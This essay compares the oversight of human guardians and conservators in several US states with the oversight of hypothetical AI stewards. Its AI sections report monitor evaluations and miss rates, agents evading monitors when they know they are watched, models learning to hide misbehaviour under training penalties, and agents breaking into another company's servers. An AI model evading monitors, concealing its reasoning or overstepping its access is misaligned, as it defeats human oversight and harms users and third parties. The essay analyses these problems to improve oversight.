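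Several of the sites were also still going through old files to find out which wards were alive, which a court must know before it can pursue missing accountings. Minnesota had a unified court system, one statewide case database and administrators willing to pay for auditors, none of which came with the code. Even in Minnesota, the outside contractor finished only about half of the new program before court staff took over.

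The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *New program will increase audit frequency for conservator-managed accounts* (2018) announced a second team to review accounts between full audits.

According to the Minnesota Judicial Branch, the auditors now examine every first accounting and, at regular intervals, later ones above $10,000. The second team reviews the smaller accounts. Since 2019 it has also given judges a summary of the accounts and any problems before each hearing, so judges should be less likely to overlook a finding.

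Minnesota's oversight of personal decisions is much weaker. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) found that the state did not adequately monitor the safety and wellbeing of people under guardianship, and that courts relied heavily on others, including wards, to report problems. The report did not evaluate conservatorship. The difference makes sense because a bank records every payment, but no comparable institution records whether a guardian visited or listened to the ward.

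### Logging what an AI agent does

An AI steward could leave a far better record of its conduct than a Minnesota conservator does. A bank's payment system can record each of the steward's requests as it arrives, so nobody has to type in the transactions afterwards or remember which category to use. This log would fix most of the data problems that Boyko and colleagues described, and would soon provide a history to compare new behaviour against.

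A bank or an independent company would have to keep the log so that the steward could not alter it, and would then hold an intimate record of the user's life.

Even a complete log records only what the steward did, so a benefit that it failed to claim would leave no entry. A log also doesn't settle whether a purchase was for the user's good, and the alpaca ranch truck would look like an ordinary purchase in it.

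### How well automated monitors work

An agent can take thousands of actions a day, so developers use other AI models to read the logs. Most published evidence on these monitors comes from tests in which researchers instruct an agent to misbehave. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov et al., 2025) gave agents an ordinary task together with a hidden harmful one. The best monitor rated a log of harmful behavior as more suspicious than a harmless log about 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the monitor was useful but far from reliable.

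Later monitors did better. For *Async Control* (December 2025), Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues had one team build monitors while another built agents that tried to sabotage software projects. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the final monitor missed 6% of the sabotage in a setting held back for testing. This is encouraging evidence that a monitor can cope with unfamiliar work, although the sabotage came from the same research project.

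Those error rates look worse when misconduct is rare. If one record in 1,000 contained sabotage, the monitor would flag about 11 of every 1,000 records, and only one flag would be correct. Investigators could manage that if each check took a minute, but if each took eight hours, like a Minnesota audit, they would soon be tempted to ignore the flags, as the state's auditors did with their early flags.

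Evidence from real use is scarcer. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of misconduct, so the gap does not show that real cases are always harder to catch. In many of the misses, the monitor identified the action as risky but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Minnesota's auditors faced much the same question when a conservator spent a ward's money on the family. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in October 2026 that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

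In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Neil Kale and colleagues varied what the agent knew about the monitor and what the monitor knew about the agent. Monitoring became substantially less reliable when agents knew they were being watched, and giving the monitor more information helped less than the researchers had expected. Sending only the flagged cases to people for review improved detection.

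Penalising an AI agent in training for whatever the monitor flags could teach it to evade the monitor, as happened when OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed its misbehaviour. Minnesota's first-year audits carry a milder version of this risk, because they show honest conservators what records to keep but also let dishonest ones learn what the auditors check.

A developer can find out that its monitor is failing if someone also examines records the monitor did not flag, ideally chosen at random. Minnesota's auditors reviewed accounts whether or not any of the state's ten warning signs had appeared, and that is how the state discovered that the signs did not work. If they had audited only flagged accounts, they would still have found some serious cases and could easily have concluded that the signs worked.

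## New York and Texas: too few examiners

New York's reviewers can take years to reach the accounts they are required to read, while Minnesota's central auditors had time to look even at accounts that had not been flagged. More than 28,000 adults in New York State have guardians, according to ProPublica's *The Unbefriended* (2024), an investigative series. About 60% of them live in New York City, where ProPublica counted 157 court examiners for 17,411 wards, or about 111 wards per examiner.

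State law gives guardians until May to file the previous year's accounts, but it sets no deadline for the examiners. An examiner's report goes to a court clerk and then to one of roughly a dozen judges, who each oversee about 1,450 wards. Clerks are scarce too, because the courts laid off more than 400 people after state budget cuts in 2011.

Caseloads don't fully explain the delays, since the legal aid lawyers who represent adult wards in Las Vegas have about 156 cases each. But those lawyers are employees, while New York's examiners are typically lawyers who earn a few hundred dollars a year per case. Their pay had not gone up for 14 years before a small rise in 2019. At $300 a case, an examiner would earn $37.50 an hour for spending eight hours on it, the average for a full audit in Minnesota, but $300 an hour for skimming the papers in one hour.

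### Judith Zbiegniewicz's housing

Judith Zbiegniewicz had depended on her father all her adult life. When he died, he left her a house in Queens and a debt of more than $266,000 that she had not known about, according to Kornicki's *It's completely unconstitutional* (2026). In January 2010 a city lawyer asked a judge to appoint a guardian for her, partly to stave off eviction. She had $459.88 in the bank and at first welcomed the help.

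For roughly a decade, her guardian was New York Guardianship Services (NYGS), a company with about 400 wards. It placed her in a house with a partly collapsed roof, rats, bedbugs and frequent heating failures, and took $450 a month from her small income. She complained regularly to its caseworkers. The company told the court's examiners that her housing was adequate, and ProPublica found that the examiners never challenged this claim.

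One examiner filed no reviews for four of those years. She later told ProPublica that nothing in Zbiegniewicz's finances pointed to improper spending. Examiners reviewed the file in other years but did not question spending that would have revealed the state of the house.

More examiners might have produced the four missing reviews, but an examiner who saw only the same papers could easily have approved them. A visit would have settled the matter in minutes, but New York's examiners rarely see wards in person. In Davidson County, Tennessee, which includes Nashville, social services workers visit wards, read their medical records and interview their guardians and doctors.

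Even without a visit, an examiner could have asked for the company's correspondence, which included her complaints. An AI steward would probably also be the first to receive complaints about its own work, so its overseer would need to hear from users through a channel the steward does not run.

The company's chief financial officer, Sam Blau, would not discuss individual wards but said that the company was accountable to the court and that examiners scrutinised its reports. Some Nevada guardians had used a judge's signature in much the same way. Weak oversight can be worse than none if it makes a bad guardian look supervised.

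The courts had not checked much about the company itself either. ProPublica's *Judge orders guardianship firm to return thousands* (2024) reports that NYGS presented itself as a nonprofit but had not registered as one with the state or federal authorities. New York does not require nonprofit guardians to prove their status, and it exempts them from the limits on how many cases a guardian may take and how much a guardian may earn in a year. NYGS had reached 83 wards per staff member, and researchers regard anything above 20 as a sign of trouble.

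After the first article appeared, a judge ordered NYGS to repay Zbiegniewicz $5,400, about a year's fees, for a period when it had provided "minimal services, if any". At $450 a month, ten years of fees would total $54,000.

### Yvonne Murphy's care company

The examiner in Martin Chorost's case did notice a problem. Chorost was 63, had dementia and diabetes, and owned assets worth more than $800,000 when a judge in Queens made Yvonne Murphy his guardian in 2011. Murphy hired Beacon Eldercare, a company she owned, to look after him around the clock.

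New York law bars guardians from selling health care to their wards unless the court finds that nobody else is available to provide the care or to act as guardian. In June 2015 the examiner wrote to the court that Murphy's two roles created a potential conflict of interest. A court clerk underlined "conflict of interest" and drew a star beside it. ProPublica found no record that the judge, Lee Mayersohn, ever addressed the legal question or made the required finding.

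Mayersohn ordered a health care provider to evaluate Beacon's services, and the provider judged them "appropriate and beneficial". But the problem was that Murphy was deciding how much of Beacon's care Chorost needed and checking her own company's bills. The examiner had not complained about the quality of the care. Murphy's evidence that the prices were fair was that she phoned other agencies once a year. By the time Chorost died in 2019, she had moved $417,697 of his money to Beacon. Mayersohn had given her 11 more guardianships since the hearing about the conflict.

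A year before the examiner wrote, the daughter of another of Murphy's wards had raised the same objection before the same judge, and he had let that arrangement continue as well. Gary Knobel, a Long Island judge, was only slightly stricter. He approved a payment of $20,656 to Beacon, but ordered Murphy to disclose in any future request what she earned from the company's services. The payments in that case then stopped. This is only one case, but it suggests that a judge could have curbed the practice simply by ordering disclosure.

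Client lists disclosed in a lawsuit later showed that Murphy had referred at least 20 wards to Beacon over three years. The wards paid Beacon $1.5 million, about a quarter of its income. In eight of those cases, judges had appointed her as a "geriatric care manager" rather than a guardian, and that role had no explicit rules on conflicts of interest. A rule for AI stewards could have the same gap if it covered the system that manages a user's money but not the one that recommends what to buy.

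In 2016 Murphy became guardian of Theresa Hastings, whose estate was richer. She did not file the required reports, but judges still approved her requests to sell property. She helped a business associate buy four Harlem townhouses for about $3 million, and his company sold them months later for nearly $8 million. He testified that he lent Murphy $200,000 after the purchase and that she never repaid it. In December 2019 the examiner, Alison Arden Besunder, reported serious breaches. Murphy denied wrongdoing. Another judge barred her from serving as a guardian in July 2024, more than four years after Besunder's report and six years after Hastings died.

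More staff could have helped when nobody reviewed Zbiegniewicz's file. When examiners did review it and believed the company, they needed a visit or an outside record to check what the company had told them. Neither more staff nor such checks would have saved Chorost's money, because his examiner had already found the problem and the judge let the payments continue.

### Why judges kept appointing them

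"The easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems," Nina Kohn, a guardianship scholar at Syracuse University, told ProPublica. She added that the next easiest is to ignore the ones you see. Another reason to overlook problems is that a judge who removes a guardian has to find a replacement, and New York has too few guardians.

ProPublica reports that private lawyers often refuse wards who have little money, and that two of the nonprofits that took such wards have closed. Murphy's lawyer cited the shortage in her defence, arguing that sanctions would have "a chilling effect" on people willing to serve and that the court was in "dire need" of them. Although this argument was self-serving, the court did need guardians. In September 2024, six months after the articles about NYGS began, the company was still receiving new wards. Kimberly George, who runs a nonprofit guardian,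 told ProPublica that if judges had reliable guardians, "maybe they won't have to appoint ones that they know are questionable".

A bad guardian is hard to remove when nobody is ready to take over, as an earlier investigation shows. About a decade ago, the state attorney general found that Integral Guardianship Services had improperly lent its top officials hundreds of thousands of dollars while wards sat unnecessarily in nursing homes. Integral repaid the loans and accepted reforms. It closed a few years later, leaving hundreds of wards without a guardian, and NYGS took some of them. One of NYGS's founders had been Integral's director of judicial compliance, though the attorney general's lawsuit did not name him.

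Judges and guardians have also depended on each other through patronage. In the 1990s, according to New York Focus' *Patronage Never Left* (2025), local political leaders often received paid court appointments from judges they had helped to elect. An overseer who owes the agent a favour is probably easier to replace than one who has no other agent to turn to, so a shortage of agents seems a harder problem than patronage.

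### Reforms since 2024

New York has not spent much on the problem. In April 2024 the legislature turned down a $5 million request to fund guardians for people with no money and nobody to help them, but renewed $1 million for a telephone helpline. That autumn the courts said they would appoint a special counsel and a statewide coordinating judge to oversee reform.

Two larger proposals were still unfunded in early 2025. A coalition of nonprofits wanted $15 million a year to serve 1,500 people, or $10,000 each. A committee of judges and lawyers wanted $72 million for a statewide public guardian. It expected about 20% of wards to need one, or roughly $12,600 for each of those wards. NYGS charged Zbiegniewicz $5,400 a year. The services may not be comparable, but the gap suggests that the courts had been relying on guardians who were paid too little to do the job well.

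The committee also wanted better pay for examiners, which would help with late and careless reviews. But even if judges received more findings, they would still need somewhere to send the wards.

In early 2025 the attorney general, Letitia James, was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations, including NYGS, according to people who spoke to ProPublica. Some of the organisations had grown out of Integral.

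### What Texas found in its files

Unlike Texas, New York could count its wards. Only ten of Texas's 254 counties have specialised probate courts, which must employ investigators and auditors. In the other counties, judges mostly hear guardianship cases without such staff. In November 2015 the state began sending specialists to review counties' files at no charge.

Boyko and colleagues report that by 2019 the reviewers had examined 30,416 cases in 38 counties. The reviewers recommended closing 18,819, or 62%, which left 11,597 active guardianships. They found that 41% of cases lacked required reports and that in 3,390 cases the ward had died without the court's knowledge.

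Those deaths don't mean anyone stole from the wards. Some guardians may have stopped writing to a court that never replied. But a death is about the easiest fact in a guardianship to check, because a public office records it. A court that missed a death was unlikely to notice an inflated bill.

Keeping a dead ward on a court's list wastes some effort, but leaving a living ward off it may be more dangerous because that person gets no oversight at all. New Mexico's courts had to search more than 24,000 files marked closed for wards who were still alive and under guardianship.

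The Texas specialists gave each court a spreadsheet of its problem cases. Many small counties struggled to follow up on these cases, or even to keep their lists current after the specialists left. From 2018 the state required every guardianship to be on a central register, which should at least keep the count accurate.

AI companies present a similar counting problem, because an outsider who watches product launches can't tell which unreleased models a company is already using internally. In 2026, METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained from Anthropic the dates when models became available inside the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls the day a model became available to most employees one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.

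### Assessors inside AI companies

METR had already run a pilot early in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. New York's examiners could not have learned as much about NYGS from its annual reports.

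In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station in large banks.

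Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Besides METR, Anthropic's outside evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture. In October, the company was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

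Other companies may soon have outside auditors too. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks the discussion of auditing has got ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An examiner can compare an accounting with a bank statement, but an AI assessor often has to decide what evidence would serve the same purpose. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that more people can debate it.

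### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

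A low rating can mean that the models are well behaved, or only that they are not yet capable enough to do great harm. Relying on their lack of capability is like trusting a guardian because they are too clumsy to get away with theft. It should reassure us less as models become more capable, and it would be little comfort to the users of a steward far more capable than they are.

METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures from training and time with researchers between August and October. METR did not ask to try those models itself and was not given the chance. It worked from records and interviews, a little like a New York examiner who reads the file without visiting the ward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section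 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic added that the factor might plausibly exceed two overall, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would probably not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

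The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. In the spring pilot, by contrast, redactions had hidden nothing important beyond what the report noted. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them on the grounds that the missing material was commercially sensitive and might help other laboratories speed up.

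That may well be true, but it would be a better reason to keep the details from competitors than from a second assessor bound to secrecy. At present the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that few others outside Anthropic have seen, much as New York's judges have to trust an examiner's summary. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Pay, power and replacements

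Not everyone agrees on how far METR deserves that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to step aside.

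The criticism about authority seems the most serious. METR has published unwelcome findings, including the one about the early warning threshold, so closeness has not silenced it. Chorost's examiner also spoke up, but the judge in that case had the power to stop the payments and did not use it. METR has no such power over Anthropic, which decides what to do about a finding. A rule could at least require the company to answer each serious finding in public by a fixed date, and let a regulator act if it didn't.

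Money could also compromise the assessors. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Under the White House accord, each company will presumably choose its own auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and so does a nonprofit that needs the company's permission to assess it again.

Even a regulator with full powers might hesitate to withdraw a very useful AI system. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. On those figures, giving up AI help entirely would slow a company from 2 times the old pace to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. Few companies would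 accept that loss because of a suspicion. Households that had relied on a steward for years might be just as reluctant, and so might a government whose citizens all used the same one.

A company has an advantage over a judge in Queens because it can keep the previous model ready to take over. Clark County's public guardian played a similar role, taking 39 of April Parks's cases when she resigned. An older model would cost little to keep, but it might share the newer one's faults or fail to understand the arrangements a more capable steward had made. Developers could test this by handing a sample of accounts to the older model for a month each year. If the bills went unpaid, the overseer would know that it could not yet safely remove the steward.

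## Ayudando Guardians in New Mexico: whistleblowers, bonds and insurance

Removing a guardian, even when a replacement is ready, does not bring back money already taken. The officers of Ayudando Guardians, a firm in Albuquerque, took more than $11 million from 969 clients in about a decade. Federal marshals closed the firm in 2017. Its victims waited eight years for the first large recovery, which came from an insurance company that had refused to pay.

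Susan Harris founded Ayudando (Spanish for "helping") in 2004. By the end, it was guardian or conservator for about 185 people and had managed money for another 1,200, according to a newspaper report reposted by NASGA (2017). New Mexico's courts appointed it, and the state's Office of Guardianship paid it to look after people who could not afford a guardian. SSA used it as a representative payee, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used it as a "fiduciary", the VA's term for much the same job. Each appointment probably reassured the next official, but one agency's trust in the firm adds little assurance if it is based on another agency's trust.

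### How the money left the accounts

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2017) describes the method. Harris and her chief financial officer, Sharon Moore, arranged the firm's bank accounts so that only they could see balances or start transfers. They moved money from clients' trust accounts into two pooled accounts, named "Client Reimbursement" and "Petty Cash". Harris, Moore and their relatives carried the firm's American Express cards, and the bills were paid from the pooled accounts, including one payment of $86,991 in November 2013.

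The pooled accounts also paid $206,970 towards the mortgage of Harris's son, Craig Young, in 83 cheques. About $304,863 of clients' money went on a private box and other costs at the University of New Mexico's basketball arena.

Pooling made the thefts hard to notice because Harris and Moore could refill one client's account with another's money. If a client's savings were gone when rent was due, the rent could still be paid from the pool as long as new benefits kept arriving, so the client would have had no reason to complain. By March 2017 the officers were applying for a $250,000 bank loan, supposedly to expand the business but really to put back some of what they had taken.

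The VA required much more than SSA did. Each veteran had to have a separate bank account, and the VA had to receive a yearly statement with bank statements attached. *Ayudando Guardians’ President and Chief Financial Officer Plead Guilty to Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, 2019) reports that Moore falsified both the yearly statements and the bank statements. The indictment compares what she told the VA about ten veterans with what their accounts held.

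| Veteran | Balance reported to the VA | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| C.H. | $483,151 | $2,842 |
| G.C. | $176,099 | $4,527 |
| A.G. | $161,469 | $6,406 |
| T.P. | $156,264 | $45,676 |
| P.I. | $141,983 | −$3,067 |
| Five others | $663,138 | $15,897 |
| All ten | $1,782,104 | $72,281 |

The ten accounts held about four cents for every dollar Moore reported. A careful reader at the VA could have checked every figure against the attached statements and found nothing wrong. Bank statements were the right document to check, but the VA got them from Moore instead of directly from the bank.

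### Warnings that nobody followed up

Young worked as a guardian at the firm. His national certification expired in 2011, but investigators found a framed, forged certificate with a 2018 expiry date in his office, according to Heild (2020), in *Ayudando guardian sentenced to 6 years in federal prison*. Harris also told the Office of Guardianship, in a proposal for a state contract, that Young's certification was current. One enquiry to the certifying body would have shown that it had expired.

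Young's colleagues could see something was odd. He earned $80,000 a year, more than twice what the firm's other guardians earned, while carrying half a caseload. He was rarely at work, his voicemail was full, and his computer had no mouse.

Ayudando's independent auditors also reported problems, in audits that state law required charities of its size to file with the attorney general. According to NASGA's repost, in the audits for 2011 and 2012 they reported nearly $80,000 in "employee advances", or loans to staff out of clients' money, and said they could not verify how the firm had divided one account between itself and its clients. Nobody is known to have acted on these reports, and after 2012 the firm stopped filing its annual registration on time.

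The second audit recorded that Moore had repaid an advance of $10,894. The indictment lists a cheque to Moore for the same amount, drawn on the pooled client account on 31 December 2012. The documents do not explain the match, but clients' money may have funded the repayment, in which case the repayment the auditor saw was itself a theft that covered an earlier one.

Families complained too. Lorraine Mendiola went to court in 2011 to become guardian of her mentally ill adult son, Matthew. Her lawyer persuaded her to let Ayudando take the role so that she could "just be the mom", according to Bloomberg Law's *In the Name of Protection*. The firm put Matthew in a boarding home where someone beat him and bedbugs swarmed over him. She later found him living in an unfinished garage with exposed wiring and no shower. She protested for years to the company and to the Office of Guardianship, which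 paid Ayudando $7 million over a decade. In 2016 a judge ordered her to stop her "constant communications" with both.

Judges meet some relatives who complain endlessly without good cause, so some impatience is understandable. But the office that should have separated good complaints from bad ones was not doing so. The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Emergency Risk Advisory* (2017) found that the Office of Guardianship had monitored only two of its 21 guardianship contracts in the year to June 2017. It had not addressed complaints about contract guardians or followed up with those who failed to report, and it blamed a severe lack of staff and money. If someone had looked at Matthew's garage first, even the judge's order might have done little harm.

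### The accountant and the employees

An accountant for the firm realised in about 2012 that the business had become a "family ATM", according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Ayudando Guardians victims get $4.9 million*, which cites a prosecutors' memorandum. He then signed an agreement with a lawyer for Ayudando and did not alert the authorities. All the basketball spending listed in the indictment came after that, between March 2013 and July 2017.

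In 2016 several employees who had noticed irregularities went to the FBI. A grand jury indicted Harris and Moore the following July. Investigators had identified about $4 million in diverted money by then, and the total nearly tripled as they went through the records.

People inside the firm exposed the theft, although courts, two federal agencies, a state office, independent auditors and at least one persistent mother had all dealt with the firm. Insiders knew who came to work, what the boss drove and which clients could not get at their own money, none of which an outsider could learn from an annual report. In Minnesota, too, lawyers and employees at Stephan Grisham's company had reported him. But insiders are not a dependable safeguard. Ayudando's officers had been stealing for almost ten years before any employee went to the FBI, and the one professional known to have understood the scheme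 earlier kept quiet.

All four defendants pleaded guilty in 2019. Moore received 20 years in prison in March 2020. Harris and her husband William, who also worked as a guardian, were due in court the same day but had fled the state. Marshals found them six weeks later in Oklahoma, living under assumed names. Harris received 47 years and her husband 15, according to *Albuquerque couple sentenced to federal prison in Ayudando Guardians case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico). Young received five years and 11 months. His lawyer had argued that Harris and Moore tricked him along with everyone else.

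The judge also ordered repayment, but the defendants had spent nearly all the money. Several of their houses had no equity, and forfeited property raised only $138,767 after costs. A 47-year sentence may deter other people, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

### How a surety bond works

A *surety bond* is meant to deal with this problem. The guardian buys the bond from a company called the surety, and the court holds it for the ward's benefit. If the guardian steals or otherwise breaches their duties, the surety pays the loss up to a fixed sum and then tries to recover the money from the guardian. Because the surety will want its money back, it has a reason to check the guardian's finances before signing, and it may turn away someone the court would have accepted.

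The guardian pays a yearly premium, usually a small percentage of the bond. The money usually comes from the ward's estate, so the ward is paying for protection against a guardian the court chose.

To claim on the bond, a new conservator or someone harmed by the breach sues the surety. New Mexico's law, printed in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018), makes the surety and the conservator each liable for the whole loss, up to the limit of the bond, so the ward does not have to pursue a bankrupt conservator first. Claims can continue until they exhaust the bond. But somebody has to discover and prove the breach, and the surety has no duty to look for one.

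A bond covers losses only up to its face amount. If a conservator steals $120,000 from a ward's $400,000 estate and the bond is $50,000, the surety pays $50,000. The other $70,000 has to come from the conservator, and it is probably lost if the conservator has spent it. The surety will also be seeking repayment of its $50,000 from the conservator.

New Mexico's formula would usually produce a larger bond. It starts with the value of the estate, adds a year's expected income, and subtracts money in restricted accounts and land that the conservator cannot sell without the court's permission. For a ward with a $400,000 estate, including a $250,000 house that cannot be sold without that permission, and an income of $20,000 a year, the bond is $400,000 + $20,000 − $250,000 = $170,000. If the court also puts $120,000 of savings into a restricted account, the bond falls back to $50,000. The table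 uses a premium of 0.5%.

| Arrangement | Bond | Yearly premium | Part of a $120,000 theft left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bond, nothing restricted | $50,000 | $250 | $70,000 |
| House restricted | $170,000 | $850 | None |
| House and $120,000 of savings restricted | $50,000 | $250 | None, since only $50,000 is within easy reach |

A $50,000 bond is dangerously small in the first arrangement but adequate in the last, so a court should decide what the conservator can access before setting the size of the bond. Restricting an account also costs the ward less than insuring it.

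The formula allows for one year of income, which is enough only if someone notices a theft within about a year. A conservator who took $20,000 of income every year for ten years would exceed that allowance. Ayudando's clients often had little capital but steady benefits, so a bond set this way would have protected them only with prompt checks.

### Why Ayudando's insurer refused to pay

The $4.9 million came from a crime insurance policy that SSA had required the firm to carry because it handled benefits. The policy insured Ayudando against losses from theft by its employees. Such coverage makes sense for a firm whose bookkeeper steals from it, but less sense when the thieves own the firm and filled in the insurance forms.

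The US Marshals Service took over the firm and claimed under the policy, but the insurer, Travelers, refused to pay. The government sued in March 2022, calling the refusal "unfounded and frivolous". According to the case summaries in Law360's *United States of America v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Company of America*, Travelers replied that it had properly rescinded the policies, meaning it had cancelled them from the start. It argued that it would never have issued them if it had known that its customer was "repetitively making false representations". The government answered that Travelers had waited too long to raise this. They also disagreed about whether the policy's wording capped the payout.

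No court resolved these arguments. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico reports in *$4.9 Million Secured for Victims of Ayudando Guardians Fraud Scheme Through Settlement* that Travelers agreed to pay $4.9 million at a settlement conference in September 2024, and that a final forfeiture order released the money for victims on 17 July 2025. With the $138,767 from other property, the total is about $5.04 million, which is less than half of what the firm took and roughly $5,200 per victim. Some victims may have received more, because the VA and SSA were working in 2020 to reimburse stolen benefits, according to the same office's *Part-owner and chief financial officer of Ayudando Guardians sentenced to 20 years*. Victims without a federal department to sue for them would have had a much harder time recovering money.

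Another New Mexico case suggests how hard it can be to recover stolen money through insurance. Paul Donisthorpe, who ran a trust company for disabled people called Desert State Life Management, stole $4.9 million. When he applied for professional liability insurance in 2016, he stated that nobody at the company knew of any wrongdoing, according to JD Supra. After his former clients sued, the insurer tried to rescind the policy. The 10th Circuit Court of Appeals (2022) held that the insurer had waited too long to rescind but did not have to cover the claims, because the policy excluded those "arising out of" misappropriated or commingled funds. The exclusion applied even to claims that other directors had been negligent, although Donisthorpe had acted alone, as Carrier Management (2023) reports. A second insurer had already gone to court to avoid paying, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

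A surety bond is better designed to protect the victim. It exists to cover the guardian's dishonesty, so an exclusion for theft would defeat its purpose. A surety also usually can't refuse to pay an innocent ward because the guardian lied to get the bond. It can still dispute whether a breach occurred and how much the breach cost.

### Bonds in Minnesota, New Mexico and England

Minnesota requires a bond when a conservator controls more than $10,000, and Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, requires one in every case, a judge there told the Star Tribune. Judges can also require bonds after problems arise. The parents who bought the alpaca ranch's truck had to post a bond of $200,000, about nine times what they had to repay.

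New Mexico changed its law in 2018, largely because of Ayudando and Desert State. Courts may no longer waive the bond for paid professional conservators, although they may accept another arrangement that protects the assets. Banks and trust companies with trust powers are exempt. The law also requires guardians and conservators to keep a protected person's money separate from their own and to keep records for seven years. Separate accounts would have made Harris's method harder, but the VA had already required them, so someone also has to ask the bank whether the accounts exist.

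Under the state's new checks, judges could refer suspicious cases to the state auditor, but they referred only four in the first year, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Pilot Project Report of Guardians and Conservators*. The auditor suspected that many judges did not know they could make referrals. The auditor also received complaints directly from the public but had no standing to take them to court. According to the Office of the Governor of New Mexico, a later law, House Bill 234, requires yearly reviews of state-funded guardianship services. It also requires visits to the people who receive them, and a visitor might have found Matthew Mendiola's garage.

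In England and Wales the Court of Protection appoints *deputies* to manage money for adults who cannot manage it themselves. It normally requires a deputy to take out a security bond before starting work, sets the amount case by case, and lets the deputy pay the premium from the person's funds. Local authorities are generally exempt. The court can order the surety to pay without a separate lawsuit, which should spare victims some of the delay that Ayudando's clients suffered. It ordered payment in *Re Meek* (2014), after two deputies used an elderly woman's money for large gifts, many of them to themselves.

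There is little evidence on how often bonds pay. In the follow-up of Minnesota's most serious audits, bonds supplied about half of the money that conservators were due to repay, which suggests that they matter once someone has found a loss. But a Minnesota firm, First Fiduciary, told the Star Tribune that nobody had made a successful claim on its bonds since 1959. That could reflect honest work or losses that no one could prove. A low claims rate also makes bonds cheap, so premiums may be lowest where losses are least likely to be detected.

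### Who would report an AI steward?

Ayudando's officers needed staff to answer the telephone, visit clients and explain late payments, and some of those staff eventually became whistleblowers. An AI steward could serve a million households without clerks. If it began to favour its developer's financial products, it would need no accomplice who might later feel guilty. The people best placed to notice would be the developer's engineers and safety researchers, who depend on the company for their jobs.

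A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard such cases can be to judge from outside. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

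The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. The company had brought METR in after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to the researchers' letter. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

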